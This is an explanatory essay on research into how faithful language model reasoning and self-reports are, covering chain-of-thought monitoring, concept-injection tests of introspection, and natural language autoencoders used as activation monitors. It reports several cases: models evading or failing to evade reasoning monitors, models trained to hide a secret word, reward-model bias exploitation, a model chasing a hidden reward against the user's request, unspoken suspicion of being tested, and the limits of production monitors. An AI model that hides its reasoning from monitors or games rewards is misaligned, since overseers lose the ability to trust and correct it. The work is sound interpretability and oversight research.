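In these experiments, a model that reads the hint "the answer is C" can answer C without writing out any reasoning, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated earlier experiments of this type, but made the misbehaviour hard enough that the models had to work through it in writing. The models' reasoning then revealed the misbehaviour. Emmons and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model uses to compute its answer from reasoning that only rationalises the answer.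 The older hint experiments mostly tested the second kind.

Researchers can also alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. This often changed the answer on some algebra problems but almost never on easy science questions. Newer models still depend on their written reasoning in at least some tasks, such as Smolin and Wilder's, where the probability a model gave for the same case varied with the reasoning it had just written.

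This shows that the reasoning helps to produce the answer, but an explanation can pass that test and still be inaccurate. Suppose Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before giving its answer. The written 1 might then have contributed to the 9 in 95, as the school method requires, but the text wouldn't show how the model produced the 15. In the cosine problem, the answer may well have depended on the written 0.8, even though the model had worked backward from the answer to get the 0.8.

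Newer models may also need less written reasoning, even on tasks that earlier models could not solve without it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

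### Can a model report its own states?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), the computer scientist Advait Sarkar argues that accounts like the one about carrying the 1 are "exoplanations" rather than explanations, because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. When a model gives reasons for an answer, it is again predicting text, and that text doesn't accurately reflect the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar still sees a use for exoplanations, since they can prompt a reader to think critically about an answer.

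The addition case fits Sarkar's description very well. But when a language model writes a new token, it can use activations it computed for earlier tokens, so its states could in principle influence what it writes about them. Experiments can test whether they do.

Lindsey devised the best-known test, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researcher finds the activation pattern for a concept by comparing the model's activations on that concept with its activations on other words. The researcher then adds this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The conversation doesn't contain the concept, so the model can't get the right answer by reading it.

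At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. When Lindsey injected nothing, Anthropic's released Claude models almost never reported an injected thought, but some variants trained to refuse fewer requests gave many false alarms. Models without the later training that turns them into assistants scored no better than zero after Lindsey subtracted false alarms from correct answers.

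A low hit rate may partly reflect a tendency not to report injections that the model has detected. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers carried a clear signal that would have favoured "yes". When they added a document to the prompt arguing that AI systems can introspect, the hit rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the document had just made the model more likely to answer "yes" whether or not a concept had been injected, false alarms should have risen much more.

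A model can notice an injection without knowing which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, so perfect identification would have given log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of information about which one it was. With the document in the prompt, the model's answers gave 1.05 bits. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found a similar gap in a Qwen and a Llama model. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), but both often named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". These models seem to detect that something unusual has happened and then partly guess what it was.

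*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) keeps the two abilities apart by definition. A model counts as aware of injections only if

P(reports a thought | injection) > P(reports a thought | no injection)

and a separate rate requires it both to report a thought and to name the right one. With 500 concepts, the model noticed 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often than that. A linear formula based only on the injected patterns accounted for 44.4% of the variation in how often it noticed them. So the model doesn't have a uniform view of whatever is in its activations. It notices some patterns much better than others.

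*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, came closer than concept injection to testing whether models can report the reasons for their decisions. The researchers trained GPT-4o models to make choices, for example between flats, using randomly chosen weights for features such as natural light and quiet surroundings. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights. The models' ratings of how much each feature mattered correlated with the weights their choices revealed, and training them to report some weights accurately made them better at reporting others. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have got them from common sense or from explanations written by people.

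Sarkar is right about the sum, but the paper's title goes too far, because some of a model's reports do depend on the states they describe. Still, a correct report and an invented one can be worded identically, so a reader who has only the text can't tell them apart.

### Training a translator for activations

Another approach uses a separate system to put the model's activations into words. If this worked well, it would provide much of the thought log that Chalmers wants. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two such tools. An *activation oracle* answers a researcher's question about some activations, such as "What language is this text in?" A *natural language autoencoder* describes activations without being given a question.

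Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build the second tool from two modified copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations from a single point in a text, in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of them. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Reinforcement learning then favours descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The score is

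1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h* is the original list of activations, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average over many texts. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8.

Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received activations in place of a word, so the researchers first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts. They had told Opus to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction is leading. When a description sounds like a report of thoughts, some of that wording therefore comes from Opus's guess about what another model would be thinking.

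The score doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbaliser could also score well by copying out the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that receives activations from 12 positions in a row. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-position version, so most of a good score can come from quotation.

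### Checking the translation

Researchers can check the tool by testing whether it finds something they already know is there. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested it on models trained to conceal a secret word. The tool was given the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and it recovered the word for most of the models. Another task was to detect models that had picked up broadly harmful behaviour from narrow training. The tool did better on this task than a method that only observes behaviour, but worse than the best existing methods.

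Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the tool's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often wrote "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

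A second edit bears more directly on belief and desire. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model answered 42 without mentioning the reward, but the tool's descriptions did mention it. When the researchers edited the descriptions from "even is rewarded" to "even is penalised" and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. They treat this as changing a belief about the reward. That may be right, but removing a desire for the reward would also have led the model to give the odd number the user asked for. A better test would be to ask for an even number and edit the activations so that odd ones seemed to earn the reward. The original effect was also fragile, and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

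Researchers also studied whether a model suspects that it is being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It didn't blackmail Kyle, and in one run its written reasoning expressed no suspicion of a test, but the tool's description did. The researchers couldn't check what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect its suspicion. Making prompts more realistic never raised the tool's readings and often lowered them. Changing the activations directly also moved the readings in the expected direction. The tool flagged suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote about a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The readings are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure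 how strong the model's suspicion is.

### A convincing account that is wrong

The tool often invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions for nearby words. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. False claims did not become rarer as training went on.

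A reader can catch an invented chronicle by looking at the text, but can't check "the model suspects that the user is Russian" that way. In that case, an early version of Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian, and the tool's descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed native language long before the answer. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples supported the account, but the researchers needed the training data to find them.

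The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it can infer things that the activations don't contain. Activation oracles may be more prone to this, because they can build a story from the question. One oracle that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained made up an explanation about memorable brand names when it was asked about a request to get past an electronic lock.

Even a correct description can mislead readers about how the model produced a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of the model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. With the translation tool, the agent could find the cause of the model's behavior without any training data. Typically it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. But when Lindsey and colleagues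 traced the chocolate answer in Marks's model, the path through the features for reward-model biases was weak. Stronger paths ran directly from ordinary recipe features to "chocolate", like a habit. Turning down the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The explanation "it wanted to please the reward model and believed that reward models like chocolate" therefore identifies one cause of the answer but omits the larger part of what produced it.

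Šekrst and Geld sum up this limit by saying that natural language autoencoders identify without explaining. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree. They write that an autoencoder shows what the activations encode at one point but doesn't reveal the algorithm that connects one point to the next. They recommend using it to generate hypotheses and testing those by other means. They did this when Opus 4.6 reported the right answer to a sum, 491, and ignored a tool that testers had rigged to return 492. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and also mentioned deception. A trace confirmed that the model had relied more on its own earlier answer than on the rigged result. The references to deception appeared only at the point where the model wrote 491, and the researchers took them to mean that it had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned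 to deceive anyone.

Anthropic already runs monitors on its models in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text. Lindsey writes that this translation is turning out to be tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. A monitor can be useful without matching the computation step by step, as long as it raises an alarm more often when something is wrong than when nothing is. But Lindsey doesn't think the tools are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.
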